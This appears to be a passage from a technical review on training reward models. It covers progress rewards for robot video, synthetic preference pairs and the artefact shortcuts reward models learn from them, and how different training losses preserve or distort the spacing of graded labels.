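If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The first column is nearly the same for all three versions, so a developer who looked only at successful videos would have missed the whole improvement. The last column shows that the time-trained model's final score was on average only 0.08 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

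Liang and colleagues also trained ReWiND on their own dataset, where its ranking score was only 0.01. This result is weak evidence about reversed videos, because their own model uses them too. ReWiND's small network was not pretrained on images and text, and an enlarged version did equally badly when they trained it with their own comparisons.

### Marking where things went wrong

Comparing whole attempts doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. A failed attempt may go well until its last second, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery. Nie and colleagues therefore mark events within each attempt, such as when a cup falls and when the robot regains its hold. Nobody has to specify how much progress the robot lost, only that it was less far along after the fall than before.

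For a loss followed by a recovery, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + margin)².

Here p is the predicted progress while the cup is down, and the other two values are the predictions just before the fall and after the recovery. The penalty is zero when p is below both by at least the chosen margin. With predictions of 0.40 before, 0.45 during and 0.50 after, and a margin of 0.05, the penalty is (0.45 − 0.40 + 0.05)² = 0.01. Successful attempts without such events keep their time labels.

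In a controlled comparison, Nie and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks using rewards from models trained in different ways. Averaged over the course of training, the policies succeeded 19.6% of the time with time labels alone, 19.4% with time labels and comparisons of whole attempts, and 36.7% with time labels and marked events. Keeping the same mixture of data but switching off the penalty lowered the success rate to 19.1%, so the gain came from the information about events, not from the extra videos.

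Whole-attempt comparisons didn't help here, but that doesn't contradict the results of Liang and colleagues. Their ranking test uses the score at the end of each attempt, while the reward in this experiment depends on changes from one moment to the next.

Time labels were useful in one respect. Nie and colleagues measured how often predictions were consistent with the marked events and how much the predictions varied within an attempt.

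| Training | Events that predictions obeyed | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 42% | 0.593 |
| Events only | 59% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54% | 0.510 |

The model trained on events alone was best at getting the direction right, but its predictions were all nearly zero. The differences between them were so small that, when multiplied by a fixed coefficient, they gave a policy almost no reward. The events correctly specified order but not scale, which the interpolated labels supplied even though they were inaccurate. The model trained on both produced better policies than a model trained on either alone, though it still got many of the events wrong.

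On real robots, policies trained for 30 minutes with Event2Reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on three insertion tasks, such as pushing in a plug, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three easier tasks, the success rates were 90.0% and 81.7%. Adapting the model to each task took five successful attempts and five flawed ones, and a person needed about a minute to mark the events in the flawed ones. Marking events is quick enough that a developer gains little by avoiding human judgement altogether.

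### Grading frames by what the robot has achieved

Liu and colleagues replace the time labels with grades from an AI model. For each task, the model writes a marking scheme with stages and criteria, then grades every frame against it. Grades can stay level or fall, and a failed attempt can earn partial credit. The training set holds 16,321 graded videos, a small fraction of the million or more used to train Robometer.

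Their model, Yuheng, also addresses a problem that better labels alone can't solve. An instruction such as "close the drawer" doesn't define a scale, so reaching the handle could be 20% of the job under one marking scheme and 60% under another. Yuheng therefore receives a few frames from one successful attempt, each with a stated level of progress, and places new frames on that scale. If the reference frames are at 0%, 25%, 70% and 100%, a training frame graded 56.5% gets a soft label with 30% of its weight on the second reference frame and 70% on the third. This is also interpolation, but it happens after a judge has graded the frame.

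Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,101 videos from 90 unfamiliar tasks, about 60% of them unsuccessful. These are the average errors, in percentage points of progress.

| Model | All videos | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, large | 9.8 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Yuheng, small | 11.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the same reference frames | 12.0 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Robometer | 22.9 | 18.9 | 26.2 |

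Robometer and the small Yuheng start from the same general-purpose model. Robometer's error is largest for unsuccessful attempts, as one would expect from time labels, but it is also large for successful ones. The comparison favours Yuheng because Robometer can't use reference frames and because the correct answers in the test come from the same kind of marking scheme that Yuheng learned from, though people checked and corrected those answers.

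A comparison within Yuheng is fairer. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture on time labels and report that the new labels cut its error roughly in half. The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the time-labelled version learned only from frames and reference frames of the same attempt, while the full version combined different attempts. But both versions learned from real frames, so realistic inputs are not enough to make interpolated grades accurate. A developer who could write perfectly natural blends of two answers would still have to check the grades.

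GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, came within about two points of the best specialised model when it had a few reference frames to compare with. This is another argument for letting a competent judge grade intermediate examples.

### Errors, recovery and uncertain scores

Wang, Niu and colleagues test whether a model can track progress when an attempt includes mistakes. Their dataset has 3,156 attempts at two warehouse-style tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Every attempt succeeds, but 263 include a mistake that the robot or its operator then corrects. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong.

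The grades are still interpolated, but between more fixed points. Each stage has a set share of the total, and the grade rises in a straight line within it. During a mistake, the grade falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero. It then climbs fast enough to reach the stage's final value on time. Suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames and a mistake lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. The grade reaches 0.35, falls to 0.30, and then climbs at twice its original speed. Without the mistake, it would have been 0.40 at frame 60.

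These grades move in the right direction, but the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much progress it undid. The grade falls by the same amount whether a bottle slips slightly or drops to the floor, if the robot takes equally long over each. The results therefore show how well a model reproduces this scale, not whether people would agree with the scale.

Wang, Niu and colleagues compared their model, REMORA, with an earlier model, SARM, and trained both on the repaired grades. REMORA's average error was 1.1 points on parcels and 3.3 on bottles, compared with 1.8 and 3.5 for SARM. SARM was slightly better at ordering the frames of bottle videos. Because both models learned from the same grades, the comparison doesn't measure what the repair contributed.

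Another of their tests shows a general weakness of intermediate scores. The same camera image can belong to an early stage or a late one, as when a robot picks up several similar objects in turn. If a model gives equal probability to 0.2 and 0.8, its average prediction is 0.5, which matches neither possibility. REMORA instead assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate.

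When Wang, Niu and colleagues replaced this rule with the median of the probabilities, the error on bottles rose from 3.3 to 6.0 points. On parcels, where only one of 196 test attempts included a mistake, the median did just as well. A score of 0.5 can thus mean that a task is half done, or that the model's probabilities are split between barely begun and nearly finished. A reward model that outputs a single number gives a policy the same reward in both cases.

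## Do synthetic preference pairs teach quality or traces of how they were made?

Developers of text reward models often create training pairs without a judge. They have a language model write one answer that should be good and one that should be bad, then label the pair accordingly. These pairs have only two grades, so they can't show whether a label of 0.6 is right. But as with blended answers, the label records how the developer made the answer, not how good it turned out. If the method leaves a trace in the text, a reward model can learn the trace instead of the quality. Researchers have tested this for synthetic pairs, and their results are the closest available evidence about blended answers.

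### Five recipes

| Recipe | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | Written under an instruction to be harmless, for example | Written under an instruction to be harmful | Stock phrases that each instruction brings out |
| Stronger against weaker model | From the stronger model | From the weaker model | Each model's style and usual length |
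| Best against worst sample | The sample that an existing reward model scores highest | The sample it scores lowest | Whatever that reward model overrates |
| Altered instruction | Responds to the real request | Responds to a similar but different request | Wording shared with the request |
| Deliberate errors | A correct answer | The same answer with mistakes added | Marks of the editing |

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) generated each pair from two contrasting prompts, one encouraging better answers and one encouraging worse, and labelled the answer to the first prompt as preferred. Policies trained on these pairs did better at harmlessness, helpfulness and outlining stories than policies trained with RLAIF, in which an AI judge supplies the preferences. This was true whether a model with 7 billion or 30 billion parameters had produced the pairs. Opposite prompts usually produce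 clearly different answers, so fewer labels are wrong. However, *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the answer to the first prompt isn't guaranteed to be better, since the model may misunderstand an instruction or produce an unlucky sample. Its method therefore also has the model score both answers.

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) presents ALMoST, a method that assumes a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt writes the better answer. People preferred the resulting chatbot to Alpaca, an early open model, in 55.0% of comparisons. The assumption is reasonable on average, but it means that the model and prompt used to produce an answer almost perfectly predict its label.

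*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reversed this recipe for part of its reward model's 82,000 training pairs. It took good answers from a weaker model and bad ones from a stronger model, for instance by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. According to the paper, the pairs would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. Reversed pairs alone would teach a reward model to dislike the stronger model's style, so they need to be mixed with ordinary pairs, as they were here.

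*West-of-N* (2024) avoids the problem of different writers by pairing the best- and worst-scored of several answers from one policy. This improved reward models first trained on human preferences as well as those first trained on synthetic ones. In *Limited Preference Data?*, a similar method with eight times the original data raised the average score of a reward model's selected answers from 1.49 to 1.93, as measured by a second reward model. But the pairs reflect the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer overrates long answers, the winners will tend to be long.

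*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, creates preference pairs by altering instructions. A language model writes a variation on a request and answers the variation, and that answer is used as the rejected response to the original request. Training on such pairs raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy as a judge on the RewardBench test from 75.4% to 88.3%. Some of RewardBench's hard pairs also include an answer to a different instruction, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with this way of making pairs.

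### Judging a picture without seeing it

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a ByteDance model for images and text, reports that reward models trained on deliberately edited answers tend to learn the editing pattern. It cites *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments show how severe this problem can be.

Li, Wen and colleagues used three collections of paired answers to questions about pictures. For POVID, GPT-4V inserted mistakes into correct answers, such as a wrong colour or a wrong relationship between objects. For RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in a model's answers, and the corrected answer is the preferred one. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked unedited answers from twelve models. The researchers trained reward models on each collection with and without the pictures, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection.

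| Collection | Accuracy with pictures | Accuracy without pictures in training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |

A reader who can't see a car usually can't tell whether an answer gets its colour wrong. But the POVID model picked the correct answer from the text alone 99.5% of the time, so it must have recognised the edits. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the inserted mistakes often added descriptive details unrelated to the question. Length was another clue, because the preferred answer was longer in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. The text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced the test pairs for length, so the models were also using subtler clues.

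The POVID model that was given the pictures did no better on other collections. In at least one of these tests, its accuracy fell to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Across the three collections, reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the collection they were trained on and 68.1% on the others.

VLFeedback contains no inserted mistakes, yet its text-only model also scored 85.4%, so high accuracy without pictures is not always a sign of editing. Some of that accuracy may be legitimate, since a muddled or unhelpful answer can look bad without the picture, and some may come from recognising the style of the better models. Natural answers can therefore contain shortcuts too, although the model trained on VLFeedback transferred relatively well.

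Li, Wen and colleagues measured how much the reward models relied on text by dividing each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly and pairs that it got wrong. The model given pictures was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group. Part of this gap probably reflects pairs that are hard for any model, but its size suggests that the two models often used the same clues.

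Their repair trains both models side by side and gives each pair the weight

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with pictures).

Suppose the loss with pictures is 0.4. If the pair is easy for the text-only model, with a loss of 0.1, the weight is 0.2. If the text-only model gets the pair wrong, with a loss of 1.6, the weight is 0.8. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the text is misleading. Accuracy on other collections rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own collections fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

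Li, Wen and colleagues found that the shortcut also affected best-of-64 selection. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness, answers scored 73.3 without selection, 69.6 when the ordinary POVID model selected them, and 73.8 when the repaired model did. The ordinary POVID model did improve scores on two other tests, so it had learned something useful along with the shortcut.

### When deliberate errors help

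*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., 2024) reports better results with deliberate errors. The models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs to train the answering model without a separate reward model. In both training sets, the preferred answers came from those GPT-4V had ranked highest. The rejected answers were other models' unedited answers in one set and deliberately corrupted answers in the other.

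| Training pairs | Helpfulness (LLaVA-Bench) | Faithfulness to the picture (MMHALBench-V) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 2.75 |
| 5,000 with unedited rejected answers | 83.1 | 3.00 |
| 5,000 with corrupted rejected answers | 88.6 | 3.01 |

Corrupted answers did at least as well on these two measures, though the score on a test of broader knowledge and reasoning fell from 43.9 to 42.2. Part of the gain may come from imitating the preferred answers, which often came from stronger models. A shortcut may also do less harm in DPO, because no separate reward model scores the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces later. These results therefore show that edited pairs can be useful for training, but not that a reward model trained on them would be reliable.

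The way a developer induces errors can leave a trace. Amirloo and colleagues tried to provoke mistakes by showing a model noisy pictures, but its answers tended to mention that the picture was blurry. A reward model trained on these answers could learn to reject any answer containing the word "blurry". The researchers had more success when they hid most of the picture from the model's attention and had it finish sentences from the correct answer. The correct and incorrect answers then shared most of their wording, and the mistakes read more naturally.

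### Adding noise to an answer's embedding

LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?*, adds noise to one answer's embedding at a time instead of interpolating between two. The new example keeps the original label, so a noisy copy of a preferred answer still counts as preferred. LENS therefore provides evidence about whether a reward model can learn from artificial embeddings, but not about whether a graded label such as 0.6 would be accurate.

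LENS starts with 1,000 pairs of answers. A language model converts each answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a small network, compresses the embedding to 16 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from them. LENS adds random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back into full embeddings. It then pairs real and synthetic good answers with real and synthetic bad ones, and trains a small reward model on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

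To test the reward model, the researchers used it to choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model, Skywork, scored the chosen answers. These are the average Skywork scores on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Original data | 2× data | 4× data | 8× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
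| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| New embeddings drawn from a bell-shaped distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| Best against worst written answers | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |

Adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers in an embedding barely helped, and drawing new embeddings made results worse. Most combinations of 4,096 numbers probably don't correspond to anything a person or model would write. The compression keeps the synthetic examples closer to real answers. LENS also beat the written answers, even though a reward model trained on more than 100,000 human preferences had ranked them. On summaries of Reddit posts, LENS raised the score from 0.78 to 1.48, while written answers raised it from 0.69 to 1.23.

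The score depends on the amount of noise. With four times the data, it was 1.63 at a noise variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01 and 1.51 at 1.0. Too little noise produces near-copies of the original answers, and too much produces unrealistic answers or reverses the order of a pair.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The first theorem in *Limited Preference Data?* limits how far noise can shrink the gap between a good answer and a bad one. Suppose an ideal reward model scores the original pair and its synthetic version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

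new gap ≥ old gap − 2L_r(L_g t + ε)^α.

Here t is a limit on how far the noise moves the 16 numbers, and ε is the autoencoder's largest error in reconstructing an embedding. L_g limits how much the reconstruction can change when the 16 numbers change. L_r and α (between 0 and 1) limit how much the ideal score can change when the embedding changes. If the old gap is larger than the amount subtracted, the good answer still scores higher.

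The noise limit is

t = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of compressed dimensions. At a variance of 0.01, σ is 0.1. With d = 16 and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.64. With 4,096 dimensions it would be about 6.6, which helps explain why compression makes the order easier to preserve.

The theorem doesn't guarantee much without values for L_r and L_g, which the researchers don't estimate. Suppose L_r, L_g and α are all 1, and ε is 0.83, the average reconstruction error they report. The amount subtracted is then 2 × (0.64 + 0.83) = 2.94. The average gap between original answers was 2.86, so the bound would allow an average pair to swap places.

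The researchers ran a more informative, direct check by scoring the pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 human preferences. Of the pairs, 93.9% kept their original order, and the average gap shrank only slightly, from 2.86 to 2.64. By that model's scores, most labels therefore still held despite the noise.

A second theorem is meant to show that synthetic pairs reduce a reward model's error once there are enough real pairs, but its proof reverses an inequality. With N real pairs, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.5), while the error from imperfect synthetic pairs shrinks more slowly, at about N^(−0.26). Synthetic pairs should therefore help less as real data accumulate. With the researchers' own estimates, the condition for synthetic pairs to reduce error holds for fewer than about 66 real pairs, not for more than 66 as they conclude.

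LENS may still help with larger datasets, because the theorem compares upper limits on the errors, not the errors themselves. In the experiments, LENS helped at every size from 100 to 50,000 real pairs. The evidence for using it therefore comes from those experiments rather than the theorem.

### Whether LENS learned a trace

LENS may also introduce a shortcut. Its autoencoder uses separate final layers to compress good and bad answers, and its training pushes the two groups apart. Synthetic embeddings could therefore carry traces of their label that have little to do with quality. Most of the gain from synthetic data depended on the separate layers. With four times the data, the score was 1.96 with separate final layers and 1.47 when good and bad answers shared every layer, compared with 1.43 without synthetic data.

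Pushing the groups too far apart also lowered the score. The researchers suggest that the pairs became too easy, which is the problem Nemotron-Cascade's developers tried to avoid.

The best-of-16 test gives some evidence that the reward model learned more than the autoencoder's traces, because it uses answers written by a language model. A reward model that had learned only those traces would not be expected to choose better answers. The chosen answers did improve, but Skywork supplied the scores. If LENS and Skywork both reward a certain style, the score will rise whether or not people like that style.

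The researchers also used each reward model to choose answers for training a language model. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on LENS's choices to the one trained on choices from the reward model that used written synthetic pairs, by 61% to 39%. This is useful support from a different judge, but GPT-4 is also an AI, and a comparison by people would be stronger evidence.

### Blended pictures as rejected examples

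In MergeMix, the winner and the loser differ only in the blending. Jin and colleagues pair a clean picture with a blended one, keep the answer text the same, and require the clean picture to lead by a margin of 1 − λ. This margin resembles an interpolated grade, but it is less closely linked to the picture than the formula suggests.

Before using the mixing weight λ, the method replaces it with a random draw from a bell curve, then rescales the draws to run from 0 to almost 1. The curve's centre depends on how much the image encoder has compressed the picture. According to the text, the original λ affects only the curve's width. Two pictures with the same share of the original visible can therefore have quite different margins, so the method can't cleanly test whether a margin of 1 − λ is accurate.

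The benefit was also small. Across nine tests of answering questions about pictures, the open model LLaVA averaged 66.31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.40 with MergeMix pairs added. Pairs made with plain mixup lowered the average to 65.62. MergeMix's advantage grew to 0.50 points when the models received a shortened version of each picture, and it was 0.41 points for the newer model Qwen2.5-VL.

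### Answers written to a set quality

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) come closer to intermediate grades in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*. Their task is to explain why one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They built five explanations for each pair of sentences and assigned each explanation a range of scores. The examples here explain why "A man is playing guitar on stage" supports "A musician is performing".

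| Level | Score range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.70–1.00 | Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance |
| Good | 0.50–0.85 | The premise entails the hypothesis because playing guitar on stage is performing music |
| Fair | 0.30–0.70 | The premise supports the hypothesis |
| Poor | 0.10–0.50 | An explanation that wrongly calls the sentences contradictory |
| Nonsense | 0.00–0.30 | A sentence about penguin migration and umbrellas |

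People wrote the gold explanations for the main dataset. The other four levels come from templates, and the researchers set their order in advance, much as D-REX ranks robot runs by how much noise they contain. They draw each score at random from its range, then adjust it. Naming the correct relationship adds 0.05, a word such as "because" adds 0.03, and sharing enough words with the original sentences adds 0.02. Adding "because" doesn't make a bad explanation better, so these adjustments build small shortcuts into the grades.

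Four language models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters achieved perfect ranking scores on this kind of data. Bailleux and colleagues conclude that well-structured data matter more than model size. A simpler explanation is that the templates are easy to recognise, so a model can learn that "The premise supports the hypothesis" ranks in the middle without learning what makes an explanation mediocre. Real mediocre explanations vary much more and may combine a relevant observation with a subtle mistake.

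On 200 held-out examples, one of the researchers' reward models put 87% of pairs in the intended order. People supplied only the gold explanations and did not judge the order of the other four, so this figure measures how well the model learned the designed scale, although the researchers describe it as human validation.

Evidence of transfer is limited. Bailleux and colleagues tested their models on three sets of commonsense questions without further training, but the main text doesn't report the scores. The models did well on other collections of sentence pairs, although the researchers had graded those pairs using similar templates. A policy trained with one of the reward models produced explanations rated 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for direct generation. So the grades were useful on the original task, but it is unclear whether they would be accurate for mediocre explanations that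 people wrote.

### Testing on natural answers

The most important control is the missing experiment described earlier, which would use real answers to compare reward models trained with and without blends. People should grade those answers, and some should be mediocre. The POVID model's perfect score on edited answers shows that accuracy on held-out blends can't replace this test.

When Li, Wen and colleagues moved a reward model from one collection to another, both the questions and the way the answers were made changed, so unfamiliar questions could explain part of the drop in accuracy. A developer can separate the two causes by testing the model on blended and natural answers to the same questions.

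### Looking for the trace

A developer can also train a classifier to distinguish blends from natural answers. If it does no better than chance, it has found no trace, though a stronger classifier might. If it succeeds, the trace is harmful only when it also helps predict the grade. For example, if the same program paraphrased every answer in the training data, a classifier may recognise the program's style, but that style won't help predict the grade.

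A sharper test is to train a classifier to predict the grade from information that shouldn't be enough to judge quality. Li, Wen and colleagues removed the pictures. For the explanations, a developer could remove the two sentences they are meant to explain. For averaged embeddings, the classifier could receive only the vector's length, which shrinks as the mixture becomes more even. If the classifier predicts the grades almost as well as the full reward model, the reward model has an easy shortcut available. Some aspects of quality, such as fluency and spelling, are visible without the question, so the developer should run the same test on natural answers for comparison.

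A developer can also test the reward model on blends of two good answers or two bad ones. These have the same kinds of seams as a blend of good and bad, but interpolation labels the good blends 1 and the bad blends 0. If the model gives a blend of two good answers 0.5, it may have learned to measure mixing. The score may also be right, because splicing two good answers can produce a bad one, as with the two drug doses. A person therefore has to grade a sample of these blends before the developer can interpret the scores.

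### Shuffling the grades

The last control keeps every blend but shuffles the grades among them, so a blend with λ = 0.8 might be labeled 0.3. The reward model trains on the same texts and the same overall spread of labels, but the grades no longer match the blends. Comparing it with a model trained on the correct λ shows whether any improvement comes from the grades or just from the extra examples.

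Shuffling the grades can't detect a shortcut by itself, because it breaks the grade's link to the trace as well as any link to quality. A developer also needs to use natural answers.

| Correct grades beat shuffled grades on held-out blends | Correct grades beat shuffled grades on natural answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The grades taught something about real quality |
| Yes | No | The model learned a trace of the mixing |
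| No | No | The grades taught little, and any benefit came from the extra examples |

Training on shuffled grades can also make a model worse. With squared error, the model will tend to give every blend the average label, about 0.5, and this may flatten its scores for real answers too. So the model trained on correct grades should beat both the shuffled version and a model trained without blends.

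## Does the training loss preserve the spacing of the grades?

A reward model trained on accurate grades can still learn inaccurate scores, because some training losses are lowest when the scores are spaced quite differently from the grades. The table lists the main losses that accept a grade. A gap is the difference between two answers' scores. The last column assumes accurate grades and a model flexible enough to fit them.

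| Loss | What the grade describes | When the loss is lowest | Scores can be faithful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One answer | The score equals the average grade | Order, spacing |
| Cross-entropy with a soft label | One answer | σ(score) equals the average grade | Order, and probability after applying σ |
| Bradley–Terry with a soft label | A pair | The gap matches the stated probability | Order, probability, sometimes spacing |
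| Bradley–Terry with a margin | A pair | The gap is as large as possible | Order |
| Ordinal regression | One answer or a pair | The score or gap lies well inside its grade's range | Order, probability of each grade |
| Listwise ranking | A group | The scores strongly favour the given ranking | Order, and spacing if the list ranks gaps |

### Grading one answer at a time

Squared error compares the score with the grade directly. If similar answers have different grades, the loss is lowest when the score is the average of those grades, so random errors in the grades tend to cancel but systematic ones don't.

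Cross-entropy first converts the score z into a probability σ(z), then compares that with the label y:

loss = −y log σ(z) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z)).

It is lowest when σ(z) = y, which means that z must equal the log-odds of the label, log(y / (1 − y)).

| Label | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |

The steps from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 0.9 are equal in log-odds, although the first is a difference of 0.25 in grade and the second only 0.15. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is larger in log-odds than the step from 0.5 to 0.9. A developer who trains with cross-entropy and uses z as the reward will therefore reward a policy more for perfecting a very good answer than for turning a mediocre one into a good one. Using σ(z) as the reward restores the original spacing.

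*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) compares regression with classification for reward models that grade each step of a solution. Both models started from the same language model and learned from mathematical solutions whose steps people had labelled good, neutral or bad. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the regression model scored 60.6 and the classifier 56.5. On MR-Ben, a similar test that covers several subjects, the scores were 30.9 and 25.8.

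On ProcessBench's olympiad problems, the regression model found the error in 48.4% of flawed solutions, compared with 35.7% for the classifier, but it accepted only 56.0% of flawless solutions, compared with 87.3%. The loss may not explain this difference, because the classifier's training labels merged "neutral" with "good". The regression model was more likely to call a step wrong, as one would expect if neutral steps no longer counted as good. The tests also measure where a model finds an error, not how it spaces its scores.

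Pisano and Navigli also graded about a million steps from planning puzzles by rule. An impossible move gets 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, one that the solver must later undo 0.5, a detour 0.75 and an optimal move 1. Adding these steps to the training data raised the regression model's scores to 62.9 on ProcessBench and 36.8 on MR-Ben. The grades were useful, but regression treats the equal gaps between them as equal differences in quality. Even their order is debatable, because an impossible move leaves the puzzle unchanged but gets a lower grade than a move that makes the goal unreachable.

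### Blends under a logistic loss

Cross-entropy can also conflict with the way a model scores blends. Suppose a developer blends final embeddings below a linear score layer, so the log-odds change in a straight line from −s for the bad endpoint to s for the good one:

z = s(2λ − 1).

The label λ also follows a straight line, but σ(z) is an S-curve, so no value of s fits every blend. If all mixing weights are equally likely, the average loss is lowest when the average of (σ(z) − λ)(2λ − 1) is zero, which happens near s = 2.6. The table shows the resulting probabilities and those from a training set in which half the examples are unblended endpoints.

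| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Blends only (s ≈ 2.6) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Half unblended endpoints (s ≈ 3.5) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

A reward model trained only on blends scores the real good answer 0.93 instead of 1. Adding real endpoints to the training data brings that score closer to 1 but moves the λ = 0.75 blend's score further from its label.

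This example is an illustration, not an experimental result. The raw scores z are evenly spaced only because the score layer is linear, and they would be evenly spaced whatever the blends' real quality. A network with non-linear layers above the blend could fit the labels better.

### Soft labels on pairs

For a pair, a soft label p is the target probability that the first answer is preferred. If Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss is

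loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan et al., 2025) shows that this loss equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of (1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the gap. When p = 1, the penalty is zero and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but when p = 0.9, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20.

With a margin, the loss is −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the reward gap and m is larger for stronger preferences. This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. When the gap equals m, the gradient with respect to Δ is still half its maximum size. Margins therefore encourage larger gaps for stronger preferences without specifying how large they should be.

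A soft label does specify the gap, so the developer has to convert grades into probabilities carefully. One obvious rule sets the probability p to 0.5 plus half the difference between the grades. Suppose three blends have grades of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Each neighbouring pair gets p = 0.7, which requires a score gap of 0.85, so the outer two should be 1.69 apart. But the rule gives the outer pair p = 0.9, which requires a gap of 2.20, so no set of scores can satisfy all three labels.

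Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use a rule that avoids this contradiction:

p = σ(γ × difference between the grades).

The loss is then lowest when every pair's score gap is γ times its grade difference. The scores therefore have the same relative spacing as the grades, and γ only sets their scale. With γ = 0.3, for example, a three-point difference on a ten-point scale gives p = 0.71, and a nine-point difference gives p = 0.94.

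The same conversion removes the conflict with blends. If a blend's label is σ(5.2(λ − 0.5)) instead of λ, the labels run from 0.07 at λ = 0 to 0.93 at λ = 1, and a model whose log-odds are linear in λ can fit every label exactly.

Kim and colleagues tested their rule with grades from GPT-4. On the RewardBench test, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for a reward model with 2 billion parameters and from 73.3% to 74.6% for one with 7 billion. They also had the reward models pick the best of several answers, and GPT-4 marked the picks out of ten. Models trained with the rule did slightly worse than ordinary ones when picking from 16 answers but better when picking from 256, scoring 5.28 against 5.16 for the small model and 7.45 against 7.40 for the large one. These gains are small but fit the idea that unlimited gaps encourage overfitting.

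Kim and colleagues compared softening every label by the same amount with softening according to the grades, using DPO, which trains the answering model directly. Uniform softening lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.12, while softening according to the grades raised it to 7.53. At least in DPO, the benefit seems to come from the information in the grades rather than from softening alone.

The grades can also come from other reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same human choices and used the average gap between the two answers' scores as the strength of each preference. In one pair, people preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice as the answer to a question about studying for a test. The average gap was −5.86, which gives the answer people preferred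 a target probability of 0.3%, reversing the label.

GPT-4 agreed with the original human choice in 96% of the pairs with the largest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero and 16% of those with the most negative gaps. The average gap therefore contains information about how clear a preference is. But the new labels also include any mistakes the ten models share.

### Treating a grade as a share of people

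A soft label can also represent the share of people who prefer one answer to the other. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, require a pair's labels to average to that share. They suggest telling labellers, for example, that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

A difference in λ does not measure the share of readers who prefer one blend to another. Nearly every reader may prefer a blend without a spelling mistake to one that has it, even if the two blends differ in λ by only 0.1. Treating that difference as a share of readers would understate how much they agree.

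Liu, Pan and colleagues tested how much finer labels help when they are correct on average. They used a large reward model in place of the population to get a preference probability for each pair. If that probability is 0.8, a yes-or-no label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, while a three-level label is 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The five-level scale includes 0.8, so its label can match the probability exactly. All three labels average 0.8, but the finer ones vary less.

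| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
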